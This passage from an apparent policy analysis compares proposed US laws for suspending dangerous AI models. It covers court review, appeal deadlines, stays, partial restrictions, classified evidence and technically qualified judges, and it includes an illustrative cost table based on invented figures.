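Suppose the case depended on the two conflicting novice trials of Oxbow's model. Under the House bill, the court would ask only whether the secretary's decision was arbitrary, and the secretary would probably win. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would have to decide which trial was more convincing, and the government would lose if she couldn't decide.

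Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft requires the judge to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. This omission matters less because the government must already have shown an imminent risk of mass casualties. Still, a developer could use the wording to argue that its losses outweigh a proven danger. Adding a sentence that requires the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available would prevent that.

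Calvin also thinks the draft would make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending models over catastrophic risks. This objection is stronger, because if Commerce decided not to sue, apparently nobody else could.

Anthropic benefits from rules that make its products hard to block. Hashim calls its draft bill the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch" and now focused on protecting itself. Anthropic called the policies "sensible", according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Anthropic later said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would revise it.

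The company's worry is self-interested but not unreasonable. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for protected speech, though the D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel exclusion. Both House bills give the shutdown power to a cabinet secretary whom the president can fire at any time. A judge with life tenure is good protection against a White House that blocks one company's model for political reasons. Neither text does much about the favoritism toward rivals that the Center for American Progress also fears, because neither, as written, lets a court order Commerce to act against a favored company.

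As a safeguard against political abuse, the FRONTIER Act would be the only legal means for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who gave a different reason, such as foreign policy, could still try to use another statute. The protection would be stronger if it covered any order that restricts a model, whatever reason the official gives.

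The main argument for letting the agency act before going to court is speed. But a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, sometimes before hearing from the other side, provided she can act on preliminary evidence. If she must independently resolve every scientific dispute before stopping a model, an emergency motion could turn into a trial.

The invented figures from the earlier calculation ($100 million per month offline, against a 0.1% monthly chance of a $50 billion disaster) show how much depends on trust in the agency. The table compares a court that takes 14 days to issue an order, an agency that acts at once and corrects its mistakes after 45 days, and a mixed design in which the agency acts at once but must convince a judge within 14 days.

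| How often the agency is wrong | Court first, 14 days | Agency first, 45 days | Agency first, court within 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $21 million | $15 million | $5 million |
| 30% | $16 million | $45 million | $14 million |

Agency-first leads to smaller losses than court-first as long as the agency is wrong less than about 13% of the time. People will tend to prefer agency-first if they expect honest mistakes rather than political targeting. The mixed design has the smallest losses in both rows, and it resembles what *Freedman* required of film censors. It assumes that a judge can tell a good case from a bad one in two weeks. If she can't, Congress would have to choose whether the order lapses or continues, which would reopen the disagreement between agency-first and court-first.

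### Deadlines

Aviation law has the best model for a fast appeal. When the Federal Aviation Administration revokes a certificate in an emergency, the order takes effect at once. The holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether there is an emergency, and the Board must answer within five days. It must decide the whole appeal within 60 days of filing.

The AI Kill Switch Act sets the same 48-hour and five-day deadlines, but it sends the petition back to the department that issued the order, while petitions from airlines and pilots go to a separate agency. Without an independent reviewer, a short deadline mostly means that petitions are refused sooner.

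A 60-day limit would help Oxbow a great deal, because Anthropic waited 205 days for its judgment in Washington. It would also reduce the risk under the FRONTIER Act that a 90-day order expires before any court has ruled on it.

A 60-day deadline can make rulings less accurate. Two experts can argue about a score in that time, but repeating a laboratory trial with human volunteers might take longer, and a board that has to rule on incomplete evidence will often side with caution. Congress could let only the developer ask for an extension, since the developer is the one losing money while the model is offline.

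The law also has to specify what happens when officials miss a deadline. Under the House emergency power, a provisional order lapses. This gives Commerce a strong reason to act on time, but a clerical error could put a dangerous model back online. A reasonable compromise is to let the order continue for a few more days if the agency asks a judge in time. Deadlines for judges are harder to enforce. The FRONTIER Act requires the trial court to set a schedule within ten days and expedite the case, but sets no date for a ruling.

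### One court, and no automatic stay

Both House bills would send cases to courts in Washington. Using a single route would prevent conflicting orders like those in Anthropic's two cases, and it would stop developers from choosing a court where they expect a friendly judge. But one court's mistake would apply nationwide, and no other appeals court could disagree. Developers may also dislike the D.C. Circuit's recent deference on national security.

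The two House bills each seem to send cases to the court better suited to the other. The FRONTIER Act provides a hearing, which produces a record, but then sends the case to a trial court that will mostly review that record. The AI Kill Switch Act provides no hearing and sends the case to an appeals court, which is poorly equipped to question witnesses. Swapping the courts would remove a layer of review from FRONTIER Act cases, perhaps saving several months, and would allow a judge to hear from the engineers in AI Kill Switch Act cases.

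Neither House bill lets a developer suspend an order just by challenging it. That is the right choice, because an automatic stay would give developers a reason to sue even when their case is weak. However, it also means that a developer with a good case stays offline until a judge acts.

The FRONTIER Act, however, restricts stays more than it needs to. It allows a court to stay a final order "only if" the court determines that the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Under the usual test from *Nken*, a company needs to show that it will *probably* win and that the balance of harms favors a stay. A judge who had serious doubts about the order but needed two months to resolve them would apparently have to leave it in force in the meantime. Restoring the *Nken* test would shorten the wait for a company with a strong case. It would also occasionally put a model back online that later turned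 out to be dangerous, so Congress could keep the stricter rule for orders that rest on an outside evaluator's finding.

### Partial restrictions

An order under the FRONTIER Act can be limited to certain users, purposes or channels of access, or to the time when certain safeguards are missing. Commerce might stop Oxbow from answering advanced biology questions for anyone except vetted laboratories, without restricting its coding service. The Homeland Security secretary's orders must be "proportionate" and could suspend particular accounts.

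An order that covers only biology does much less damage if it is mistaken than a full shutdown would. If biology accounts for 5% of Oxbow's revenue, a mistaken 45-day restriction costs the company $7.5 million, compared with $150 million for a full shutdown. Judges are also more willing to act quickly, because a wrong decision either way would do less harm.

Users may get around the restriction by disguising a biology question as something else or stealing a vetted laboratory's password, so someone has to keep checking. A partial order is also nearly useless for a model whose weights are already public. The FRONTIER Act permits partial orders but does not require the secretary to consider one. Congress could require any final order of full suspension to explain why nothing less would work. Requiring that explanation in the provisional order too would take time on the first day, when the government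 has the least to spare.

### Secret evidence

The right to see everything the secretary relied on has no express exception for classified material. But the government would resist handing over a list of a model's correct answers about pathogens, and the parties to the first such case could spend weeks arguing over access alone. It would be better for the statute to settle the question by giving access to lawyers and experts with security clearances.

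Experts with security clearances would catch scientific mistakes that a judge reading classified evidence alone would miss. Clearances can take months, so the government should clear a pool of experts before any dispute begins. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already keeps a list of outside advisers eligible for access to classified material, some chosen for their technical knowledge.

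Each additional person who reads the secret evidence could leak it. Restricting access, however, makes the evidence harder for the developer to challenge, because a cleared lawyer usually cannot discuss it with the client, and the engineers who could spot an error in the test may not be allowed to see it. Clearing one or two of Oxbow's own engineers would help more than clearing another lawyer, but the agency would then have to retire any test questions it disclosed to them.

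### Judges who understand the technology

The FRONTIER Act sets no qualifications for the hearing officer. Patent law does better by requiring the Patent Office's judges to have "competent legal knowledge and scientific ability". A hearing officer who had worked with deployed models, for example, would probably have recognized on the first day that Anthropic could not shut Claude down inside the Pentagon's systems.

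Few people have both kinds of training in AI, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude some of them. A specialist who left the industry five years ago might also be confidently wrong about current models, and so arguably be a worse choice than a generalist who knows to ask questions.

Appointing a neutral expert for each case would be cheaper and easier to arrange than a permanent technical court. Federal judges can already appoint expert witnesses, though they seldom do. An AI law could require the hearing officer to name one within a few days of a request, from a list approved by both industry and government. The expert could repeat a disputed test or explain why two laboratories got different scores. This might add a week to the case. The parties would also need to be able to question the expert, because a judge may simply adopt a neutral expert's conclusions.
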